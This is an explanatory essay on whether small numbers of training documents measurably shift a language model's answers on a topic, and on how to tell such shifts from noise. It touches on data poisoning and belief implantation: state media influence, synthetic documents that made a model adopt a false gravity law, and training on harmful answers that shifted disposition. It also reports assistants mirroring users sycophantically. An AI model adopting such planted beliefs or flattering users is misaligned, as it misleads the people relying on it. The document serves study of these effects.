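# Can a small number of training documents change what a language model says about a topic, and what counts as a measurable change?

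## What it means to shift a model's picture of a topic

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage continues. Nearly everything it can output about people, countries, products and ideas comes from documents such as web pages, books, scientific papers and forum posts. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program so that its predictions fit those documents better. If someone adds documents about a topic to the training data, the model's answers on that topic may change. How many documents this takes, and how large a change must be to count as more than chance, are open empirical questions.

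The companies and institutes that build models have an interest in the answer because they choose the training documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model whose developers drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and repeated some of the better text. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average a little shorter than an English word.) Every such choice also changes how much the model reads about any given subject.

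Some people who write in public want to influence language models. In *You Should Write More Online*, the essayist Gwern argues that people who stay silent erase their facts and values from future models. The blogger Scott Alexander is more doubtful in *Writing For The AIs*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He reasons that if a model takes a weighted average of everything ever written about religion, one essay for atheism would barely change it, and only someone who publishes 5,000 novels on the theme has a chance of making a difference. He also expects developers to impose neutrality on sensitive subjects later in training, whatever the documents contain.

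Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, argue that governments that control their media can shape model outputs through the training data. This is easy to confuse with the effect of retrieval, in which an assistant looks up web pages when it is asked a question. Training changes the model, whereas retrieval leaves it unchanged, so a retrieved page's influence ends when the page is removed. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 4.0% of their Latvian answers and 9.8% of their English ones, but the figure for Russian was 34.6%. The investigators attributed the differences mainly to retrieval.

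### From a document to a change in the weights

The adjustable numbers inside a model are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training on a document starts by cutting it into tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the procedure checks how much probability went to the token that does come next. The average penalty over a document of T tokens is the loss:

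loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would respond to a tiny change in it. The procedure moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the model's weights. In practice, training averages the gradient over a batch of several documents before changing the weights. Each change is a gradient step, or update.

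A language model uses the same weights for every topic, so a training step that makes one text more probable also changes its predictions about other things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model trained on a single odd text containing the colour word "vermilion" also gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand.

Training on a document once usually does much less than that. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect by repeating a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert, and compared the result with the official run, which had neither. For documents the model had not been trained on before,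 one exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token relative to the held-out partner, making each token about 2% more probable. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. For papers inserted 32 times, it reached 0.7258 nats per token, which roughly doubles the probability of each token.

The effect extended to related text. Papers from the preprint server arXiv that were in neither run's training data gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that an arXiv paper gained from being trained on once. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure reflects thousands of inserted papers and the second only one. But the first figure is more relevant to anyone who hopes to shift a model's picture of a topic rather than make it memorise a text.

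Gains from training on a fact also fade. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked the log probability of inserted facts and found that it jumped right after the update that contained the fact, then declined as training moved on to other text. On that account, a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it loses them.

### Stages of training

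The effect of a document depends partly on when it appears in training. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material (midtraining), then 50 or 100 billion more to help it handle long documents. All three steps train the model to predict the next token.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training total for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining figure. Despite its small size, this stage strongly affects the tone of answers and what the assistant declines to discuss.

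Continued pretraining trains a finished model further on plain documents, again by next-token prediction. Researchers who study small doses like it because it takes little compute. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a form of it called synthetic document finetuning, in which another model writes documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, and the target model trains on them. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

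The documents in an experiment like this are the last thing the model is trained on, so their effect has had no time to fade. A web page that enters pretraining is followed by trillions of tokens and all of post-training, so these experiments probably overstate a document's influence. The one direct measurement of how much post-training itself removes is reassuring for people who write for models. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full official post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. However, they measured the probability of the raw document text, not answers to questions, so Alexander's expectation that developers will override the corpus on religion could still be right.

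Many experiments also save money by leaving most of the model alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the correction has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many as W.

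Whether this shortcut distorts results depends on how much text has to fit into the correction. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that in continued pretraining on billions of tokens of code and mathematics, LoRA performed worse than full training even at high rank, though it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found no such gap when updating a one-billion-weight model's knowledge of events, as long as the rank was high enough. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers a possible explanation for the difference, which is that LoRA matches full training on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data exceed the correction's capacity. A few hundred or a few thousand documents should fit easily. If an experiment of that size finds no effect, a badly chosen learning rate is a more likely cause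 than LoRA itself, since the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full training.

### Answers, probabilities and activations

Researchers who write about a model's "representation" of a topic may have any of three things in mind. One is the text the model produces when someone asks. Another is the set of probabilities it assigns to competing answers. The last is its activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, on the way from question to answer. (That there is anything there worth calling a representation is itself a thesis, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends against the view that models only memorise and look up.)

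A language model computes its output in successive steps. The final layer turns activations into probabilities, and a selection rule uses those probabilities to choose words. Each step discards information, so a change at one step may not appear at the next.

In an invented example, a model is asked whether a certain brand of kettle is reliable. Before training, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and "no" 0.05. After training on some hostile reviews, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.35. If the program always picks the most probable answer, it prints "yes" both times, so an observer sees no change. If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, "no" now appears about 35 times in 100 instead of 5. The log-probability margin, log p("no") − log p("yes"), shows the shift in both cases, rising from −2.77 to −0.45. Always picking the most probable answer can also make a change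 look far bigger than it is. If two answers have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, a tiny shift switches the printed answer every time.

Real models drift in this way during ordinary training. *LensLapse* (2026) tested saved checkpoints of small Pythia models on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". In the model with 160 million weights, "Paris" was the top continuation at step 32,000 but only the third by step 143,000, with a probability of 0.022. On a similar prompt about Japan, the main competitor to "Tokyo" for part of training was "the". A low probability for the right answer can therefore mean that some bland continuation is more likely, which is a good reason to compare the probabilities of rival claims instead of reading one alone.

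A model's answer can also depend on the form of the question. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes models that answer a question correctly in free text but pick the wrong option when the same question is multiple choice.

A model's activations can hold much more knowledge than its answers show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) paired correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and defined knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores came from either the model's output probabilities or a simple classifier trained on its activations. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the classifier's figure was on average 40% higher in relative terms, but the difference was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct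 answer first even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

A model's activations are not a sure guide to its picture of a topic, because a classifier applied to them can pick up statistical features that the model doesn't use to produce its answers (*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, 2026). New documents might therefore change the activations in a way that a classifier detects but that doesn't affect the answers users see. Conversely, a developer who trains a model to stay neutral on religion changes its answers but may leave most of the underlying activations as they were.

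### What researchers mean by belief

Much of the research is about whether documents can make a model "believe" something, where belief is defined by behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use "believe" only as shorthand for the model acting as though it took the fact to be true. In this sense, a model believes a claim to the extent that its answers and actions fit the claim across many kinds of task.

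Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a debate in computer science, philosophy and economics about what it means for a system to have beliefs. One school holds that a system has beliefs exactly when assuming that it does predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder left the philosophical question open, but found that a single inferred number predicted much of how highly capable models responded to 16 differently worded requests about the same case.

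Even under the behavioural definition, whether a model counts as believing something can depend on the test. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the real inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify that law as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. An experimenter who ran only the first test would report a belief that the second test would not show.

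### Units of dose

"A small number of documents" is an ambiguous quantity. Suppose a researcher trains a model with two passes over 300 documents on a topic, each 500 tokens long.

| Unit | Dose | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 300 | |
| Unique tokens | 150,000 | 300 × 500 |
| Tokens seen | 300,000 | 150,000 × 2 readings |
| Gradient steps, if trained alone | 75 | 600 document readings ÷ 8 per batch |
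| Share of a 30-million-token run | 1% | 300,000 ÷ 30,000,000 |

If each document states the claim of interest once, the model also gets 600 exposures to it; if each states it three times, 1,800.

When a model trains on these documents alone, every one of the 75 steps uses only text about the topic. In a developer's run, the same text would be a tiny share of the data. Each update in the OLMo 2 stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated uses 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in total, so all 600 document readings would fill a seventh of one update. If they were scattered through that stage, they would appear in at most 600 of its 23,852 updates, and a single reading would supply only about one in 4,000 of the tokens in its update. They would make up roughly five of every hundred million tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining.

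Ranking two experiments by number of documents can give the opposite order from ranking them by share of training tokens. The 300 invented documents make up 1% of a 30-million-token run, while Banaei and colleagues inserted 7,814 documents, some more than once, that made up 0.135% of the tokens in theirs. Their documents were also longer, at about 5,400 tokens per inserted copy, so one of them is as long as eleven of the invented ones.

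None of these units includes the learning rate, which fell steadily to zero in that run. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates gained 0.0843 nats per token at their measured peak, compared with 0.0217 for documents inserted after update 20,000. Banaei and colleagues attribute the difference to the falling rate, though they could not fully separate its effect from that of the changing mix of surrounding text. The early documents then lost most of their lead. By the end of the stage, they had kept at most 21% of their peak gain, while the late ones had kept up to 82%.

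## Telling a real shift from noise, and a small shift from one that matters

Researchers mainly use four methods to measure how training documents change a model's answers: fixed-choice questions, open answers that a second model grades, head-to-head comparisons and log-probability margins. Two of these can give conflicting results on whether the same model changed at all, so it helps to know what each one misses.

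### Fixed-choice questions

A fixed-choice test gives the model a list of options, such as "agree" and "disagree", and the experimenter counts the answers that favour a view. It needs no grader, and researchers can borrow questionnaires that pollsters have already used. But the order of the options and the wording of the question also affect the answers.

The Political Compass is a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis and a social axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that always chose the first option, "Strongly Disagree", regardless of the statement, would score about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks like a strong authoritarian leaning. If some documents made a model slightly more likely to pick the first option, an experimenter could mistake that for a political shift. Averaging over different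 orders of the options removes this error. The problem seems to be common, since *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found order effects on four-option survey questions in all the models it tested.

Reversing a question is a stricter test of a model's opinion than rephrasing it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice, then whether it would be unwise, a mistake, or something to avoid. Seven models leaned the same way under all three reversed questions, and four switched sides under all three. When the question was rephrased so that "yes" still favoured using the tool, 15 or all 16 models leaned the same way each time. One possible cause is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists as a known risk of agree–disagree scales. An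 experimenter who uses only paraphrases could miss that training has made the model more inclined to say yes. Making "no" the favourable answer to half of the questions guards against this.

Wording can also shift the average score while individual answers look stable. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic score differed by 2.1 points between Spanish and English on the official Political Compass. With paraphrased statements, the gap was −0.03. Yet across all the models together, answers to the official and paraphrased statements correlated at 0.92 or higher.

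Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, point out that a forced choice cannot record a refusal to answer, or a model that gives way to the user in conversation. They had a simulated user talk to 13 assistants about 38 topics, either asking for the assistant's opinion or arguing one side over five turns. The assistants ended up mirroring the user at a median rate of 50% with direct questions and 79% in debate, whereas a questionnaire would have assigned each of them a fixed position.

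### Open answers and the judge model

Open answers are closer than fixed labels to what users see, and they may be steadier. When *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) changed which term a question named, the models' choice of a fixed label changed in 27% of cases, but the judgement in their free sentences changed in only 8%. Open answers do need grading, usually by another language model, called the judge.

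The model that judges replies adds less random noise than the models being tested. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful, and had a third model label their replies to questions about other subjects. When this judge labelled 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. The judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in each comparison, and the tested models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than using a better judge does.

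Bias is harder to deal with. Judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers in their own style. Using a panel of judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels made of copies of one judge and found that a forecast of the panel's accuracy assuming independent errors was typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a bias that the judges shared. Their ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with that model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same text did not.

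Kaplan argues that a judge's bias cancels out when the same judge rates the model before and after training. That is only partly right. Suppose the judge correctly marks a favourable answer as favourable with probability s, and wrongly marks an unfavourable one as favourable with probability f. If the true share of favourable answers is θ, then:

reported share = sθ + f(1 − θ)

reported shift = (s − f) × true shift

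With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a true rise from 40% to 50% appears as a rise from 48% to 55%, so a constant bias makes shifts look smaller. A bias that changes is worse because it can make a shift appear where there was none. For example, if the training made answers longer and this raised f to 0.3, the reported share would rise from 48% to 54% even though the true share stayed at 40%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for judge errors using a separate calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figures become unstable when that set is small. An experimenter should at least have people check a sample of answers from both models, since a sample from the original model alone would not reveal a change in f.

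The judge itself may change if a company hosts it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same protocol on the same named version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 in May and was zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The investigators attributed the difference to a silent update. Hosted models under test can change too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behaviour drifted even though the company documents that model name as a fixed snapshot. One component of its yes–no bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. One precaution is to grade the old and new answers in the same session, in random order.

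### Head-to-head win rates

In a head-to-head comparison, the judge sees both models' answers to the same question and picks the more favourable one. The win rate is the share of questions on which the trained model's answer wins, so 50% means no difference. This comparison can pick up differences in tone that a yes-or-no label would miss.

The order of the two answers also matters here. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the weakest judge's decisions flipped with the order in 32% of cases, and even a family of much stronger judges flipped in 12 to 15%. Adding harmless padding to an answer swayed the weakest judge 55% of the time and the stronger ones about 13%. Each pair should therefore be judged in both orders, preferably with answers of similar length.

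A win rate measures how consistently answers differ but not how much, which is its main limitation. If training added one mildly approving adjective to every answer, a careful judge might give the trained model a win rate near 100%, though few readers would notice the change. If training instead turned 10 answers out of 100 from criticism into praise and left the rest unchanged, the win rate would be only about 55%.

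### Log-probability margins

For two competing answers, a and b, to a question q, the margin and its shift are:

margin = log p(a | q) − log p(b | q)

shift = margin after training − margin before training

In the kettle example above, the shift was 2.32 nats, so the odds of "no" against "yes" grew about tenfold (e^2.32 ≈ 10). Margins are the most sensitive of the four instruments to small changes, and measuring them doesn't require randomly sampling answers or using a judge.

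Comparisons of log probability cover only the two answers that the experimenter wrote down, and the model may be far more likely to produce something else. Total log probability also tends to fall with each extra token, which penalises long answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) therefore divide by the number of tokens when they compare true and false capital cities in direct questions. The experimenter also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many hosted systems do not provide.

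Margins are also awkward for models that reason at length before answering, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning the model wrote. Reasoning can hide a shift from the other instruments too. One of Kaplan's models, trained on data in which 75% of the medical answers were harmful, gave the well-behaved answer to questions about its own power and resources only 1.2 percentage points less often than a control, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave that answer 30 points less often than the control, so the measured change depends on a setting the user can switch.

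### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 questions before and after training on some documents. The original model favours a certain view on 40 questions and the trained model on 50. Comparing the answers question by question gives:

| | Trained model favours the view | Trained model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original favours the view | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Original does not | 16 | 44 | 60 |
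| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The simplest analysis treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is then:

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) = 0.07

The gap of 0.10 is 1.4 standard errors, below the usual cutoff of 1.96. Chance alone exceeds that cutoff one time in 20, so this analysis shows no clear change.

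But both models answered the same questions, and throwing that information away is wasteful. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question instead. Here it is +1 for the 16 questions gained, −1 for the 6 lost and 0 for the other 78. The mean is still 0.10, but the standard error falls to:

√((0.22 − 0.10²)/100) = 0.046

The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 4.6, or about 1 to 19 points. It excludes zero but includes shifts so small that hardly anyone would care about them.

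McNemar's exact test uses only the 22 answers that changed. If training had no net effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6, in either direction, would be p = 0.052. The exact test just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, while the standard interval just excludes zero. I would not read much into which side of the cutoff such a close result falls on. The standard interval also relies on an approximation that is poor for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, finds that such methods usually understate the uncertainty badly when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.

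Neither figure describes how large the shift is on a standard scale. One common measure is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √0.50 − 2 arcsin √0.40 = 0.20

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### The smallest shift a test can detect

An experimenter can calculate before training whether a test is big enough. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift while keeping false alarms at 5%. This requires the true shift to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/n), or 0.5/√n, where n is the number of questions. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a handy rule:

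smallest detectable difference from 50% ≈ 1.4/√n

With 100 questions, a test can reliably detect a difference of 14 points or more, which means a true win rate of at least about 64% or at most about 36%. With 1,000 questions, the threshold falls to 4.4 points. With only 26 questions, as in a test discussed later, it is about 27 points. These figures assume that the questions are independent and that each gets one verdict, with no ties.

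By the same reasoning, the worked example has too few questions for the size of shift it found. The smallest shift it could reliably detect is 2.8 × 4.6, or about 13 points. If the true shift were 10 points, a repeat of the experiment would find a significant result only about 59% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 165 questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that better analysis can detect smaller differences without adding questions. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. For a typical pair of models that each get about half of them right, the smallest significant difference is 12 points if the analyst compares only their overall scores and 8 points if the analyst compares them problem by problem. Also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to 2 to 4 points. Wang's data all come from tests with right answers, so the gains on opinion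 questions could differ.

Miller advises against reducing sampling noise by setting the model to always choose its most probable answer. In one of his examples, the success probabilities of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Always choosing the most probable answer rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions.

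### Variation that the paired test ignores

The calculation above shows whether two particular models differ on questions like these, but not whether the documents caused the difference.

**Training seeds.** In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, using identical data and changing only the random seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, so the second model (seed 43) would have been significantly worse than the other two by an ordinary significance test, but because of the seed rather than the data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect a true difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2.

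Some measures are more stable than this. Kaplan's repeat runs agreed within their error bars. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each model with three seeds and found that scores for cognitive biases varied slightly more than scores for factual knowledge. This suggests that experiments on attitudes need at least as many runs as experiments on facts. Average scores may also hide instability. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two runs that are both 60% accurate but whose individual predictions overlap by only 20%.

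**Choice of questions.** The 100 questions are a sample of all the questions the experimenter could have asked. The paired interval accounts for this sampling if the questions were chosen at random, but not if the experimenter picked them after seeing which answers changed. Kaplan ran a pilot on seven kinds of behaviour and chose the two with the clearest changes for the main study. When he wrote new questions, the shift in one of the two behaviours fell from about 18 points to 12. Ten versions of one question also provide less information than ten separate questions. In one reading test that Miller examined, treating related questions as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size.

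Asking the same few questions repeatedly gives a more precise measure of the model's answers to those questions but provides no information about other questions. Suppose a researcher asks 10 questions 100 times each, and the model's probability of favouring the view being tested varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The correct standard error for the model's score is about 9 points, but treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives 1.6 points, almost six times too small. This matters a great deal if the conclusion is about the model's picture of a country, but not if the researcher cares only about those 10 questions, for example because they are the exact queries that customers type about one product.

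**Changes that any extra training causes.** Further training on almost anything alters a model. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on false statements about capital cities lowered a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.39 points. Training the same way on true statements lowered it nearly as much. The difference was only 0.31 points (95% interval −0.24 to 0.86), so the misinformation itself seems to account for little of the drop.

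That second model is a matched control, and it is the best protection against the last of these errors. It should receive the same number of documents, of the same length and style, at the same points in training and with the same seed. Only the content under test should differ. The right content for the control documents depends on the question. True statements are a good comparison for false ones, but they may shift the model's answers in the opposite direction and make the effect look larger. A test of what a set of favourable product reviews would add should probably use reviews of an unrelated product as the control.

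Training the control twice, with different seeds, gives a first estimate of chance variation. In the worked example, suppose one control favours the view on 47 questions and the other on 43. The trained model's 50 is ten points above the original but only three above the first control, and the two controls differ by four. The result that looked borderline significant is now well within the noise. Tian and Rizoiu similarly subtract the disagreement between two clean runs from the changes that follow training on false material.

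Two clean runs can reveal large chance variation if their results differ widely, but they may also agree by chance, so a small difference isn't evidence enough that the variation is small. Two of the three Greek runs differed by only 0.2 points, while the spread across all three was 7.7 points.

### Four standards for a shift

These problems suggest four standards, each harder to meet than the one before.

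A shift is detectable if the difference between the original and trained models exceeds what repeated measurement of an unchanged model produces. To check this, Kaplan had 40 model set-ups answer every question twice. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated topics should likewise expect about one false alarm.

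A study that detects no shift may have missed a small one. The smallest shift that Kaplan's 30 questions, each in six wordings, could reliably detect was about 3 points when a model gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when its answers were more mixed. A claim of "no effect" should therefore include the largest shift consistent with the data.

Before attributing a shift to the documents' content, researchers should check that the trained model differs from a matched control by more than runs with different seeds differ from each other. Many experiments compare the trained model only with the original, so their results should be read as upper bounds on the content's effect, at least where the extra training itself pushed the model in the same direction.

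The shift should be general, so it should persist across new wordings, reversed questions and related questions that the documents did not answer outright. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmless changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases affect scores on standard tests. These changes accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's results, and a single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Typos and spacing changes lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, by 6.5 points on average, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. These tests have right answers, and a model's opinions could well be more fragile because it has less to base them on.

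Asking related questions is a tougher test of a shift than rewording the training questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in varying proportions. On reworded training questions, the models favoured the majority group even more strongly than the training data did. On questions the training had not covered, they still moved towards that group, but less, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. The training used survey answers rather than documents, so the effect sizes may not carry over to documents. Still, the pattern suggests that a test built from the same claims as the documents will overstate how far the model's answers on the wider topic have moved.

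Averaging over a broad set of questions can hide a change, though. In Kaplan's pilot, the average over all seven kinds of behaviour did not move, because the changes were concentrated in a few of them. It is better to decide in advance which related questions the documents should affect, and to report those separately from questions they should not affect.

A shift matters if it changes a reader's impression or a decision. There seems to be no accepted threshold. Kaplan uses ±5 percentage points as a reference for "no effect", but that is his own planning figure. Cohen's labels are no better guide, because they are statistical conventions unrelated to readers. They can also mislead when percentages are near 0% or 100%. If the share of answers that falsely accuse a company of fraud rises from 1% to 5%, h is 0.25, close to the 0.20 in the worked example, but the company would surely consider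 a fivefold increase serious.

One sensible way to judge the size of a shift is to compare it with the effect of things users already change without thinking. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several language models review scientific papers. Changing the instructions or the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions of the same model line stayed between 43 and 79 points. The change of version clearly matters by this standard. A shift of 3 points would not matter much to one user, who could cause a larger one by rephrasing the question. But rephrasings by different users may cancel out, whereas a shift in the model moves everyone's answers in the same direction, so 3 points would mean 30,000 more favourable answers if a million people asked.

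The most direct way to tell whether a shift matters is to measure its effect on people or decisions. An experimenter could show people answers from either the trained model or the control, without telling them which, and then ask what they think of the product or country. If the model's output feeds into a choice, such as which of two suppliers to recommend, the experimenter can count how often the choice changes. A trained model with a 60% win rate would fail this test if its answers left readers with the same impression as the control's. A model with a 55% win rate could pass if the few answers that changed were the ones people acted on.

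## How often a fact has to appear before a model learns it

Estimates of how often a fact must appear before a model learns it range from a few hundred exposures to more than 10,000 documents, partly because of how researchers count. A training corpus can hold trillions of tokens and state one fact in hundreds of wordings, so counting a fact's appearances is often harder than measuring the model's accuracy.

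### Counting exposures

The simplest method is to search the corpus for an exact string. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index to count how often sentences from six novels occur in the training data of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Such a count is a minimum, because the search misses reprints that have a curly quotation mark or a different line break. A search for a 140-word paragraph typically finds no matches, even though both corpora contain many copies of the book it comes from.

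The number of copies of a sentence in the training data also predicts little about a model's loss on it. The two corpora hold very different numbers of copies of the same sentences, so Nik Khah tested each sentence on a model from each family to see whether the one trained on more copies had a lower loss. For models with about 7 billion weights, the rank correlation between extra copies and loss was −0.08, so copies accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Strong signs of exposure appeared only for sentences with more than about 1,000 copies. These are famous lines that both corpora repeat, so the test could not separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. Banaei and colleagues did detect the effect of a single exposure, but they inserted documents at random and averaged over thousands of them.

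For facts, researchers more often count the texts that mention both things a fact connects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to link names in 2.1 terabytes of text to encyclopedia entries. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. This overcounts, because a text can mention both without saying that Dante was born there. They read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant.

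Name-based counts can also miss exposures, because a text may refer to a football club only as "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) reduced this error by marking mentions of entities throughout English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens), using hyperlinks, names linked to entities, and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages retrieved this way for an entity did mention it. The share fell as low as 27% for a plain search that ignored capitalization and included every known nickname, because nicknames such as "City of Light", for Buffalo, New York, can also match passages about other things. Even a perfect count of this kind would measure how often a pair of entities is mentioned, not how often a fact about them is stated.

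A count of pairs also doesn't capture the direction of the question. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models often recognise a fact when its subject is a frequently mentioned entity and its object is a rare one, but struggle with the same fact in reverse.

Invented facts avoid most of these problems because the experimenter decides how often they appear. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. A language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents about each fact in each language, in the style of blog posts, adverts and forum replies. The researchers then mixed these documents at random into the pretraining data, at rates chosen to give each fact a target number of exposures. Facts with a target of 20 appeared 20.6 times on average,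 with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation for a target of 1,000 was only 32, so the count is least precise, relative to the target, when the target is low.

The drawback of an invented fact, such as the claim about Arqous, is that no other document contradicts it and the model starts with no information about it. Curves from invented facts therefore show how a model learns something new, and probably understate how often a fact must appear to change what a model says about a familiar topic.

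Gaber and colleagues also showed that exposures in different languages should not be added together. They trained models on text that was half English and half Arabic, and estimated how much one exposure in each language raised accuracy on questions in the other. An exposure in the other language was worth only 0.9% of an exposure in the question's own language in a model with 360 million weights, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion.

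### Accuracy and the number of exposures

Kandpal and colleagues published the best-known early measurement of how a model's accuracy rises with the number of relevant training documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of general-knowledge questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

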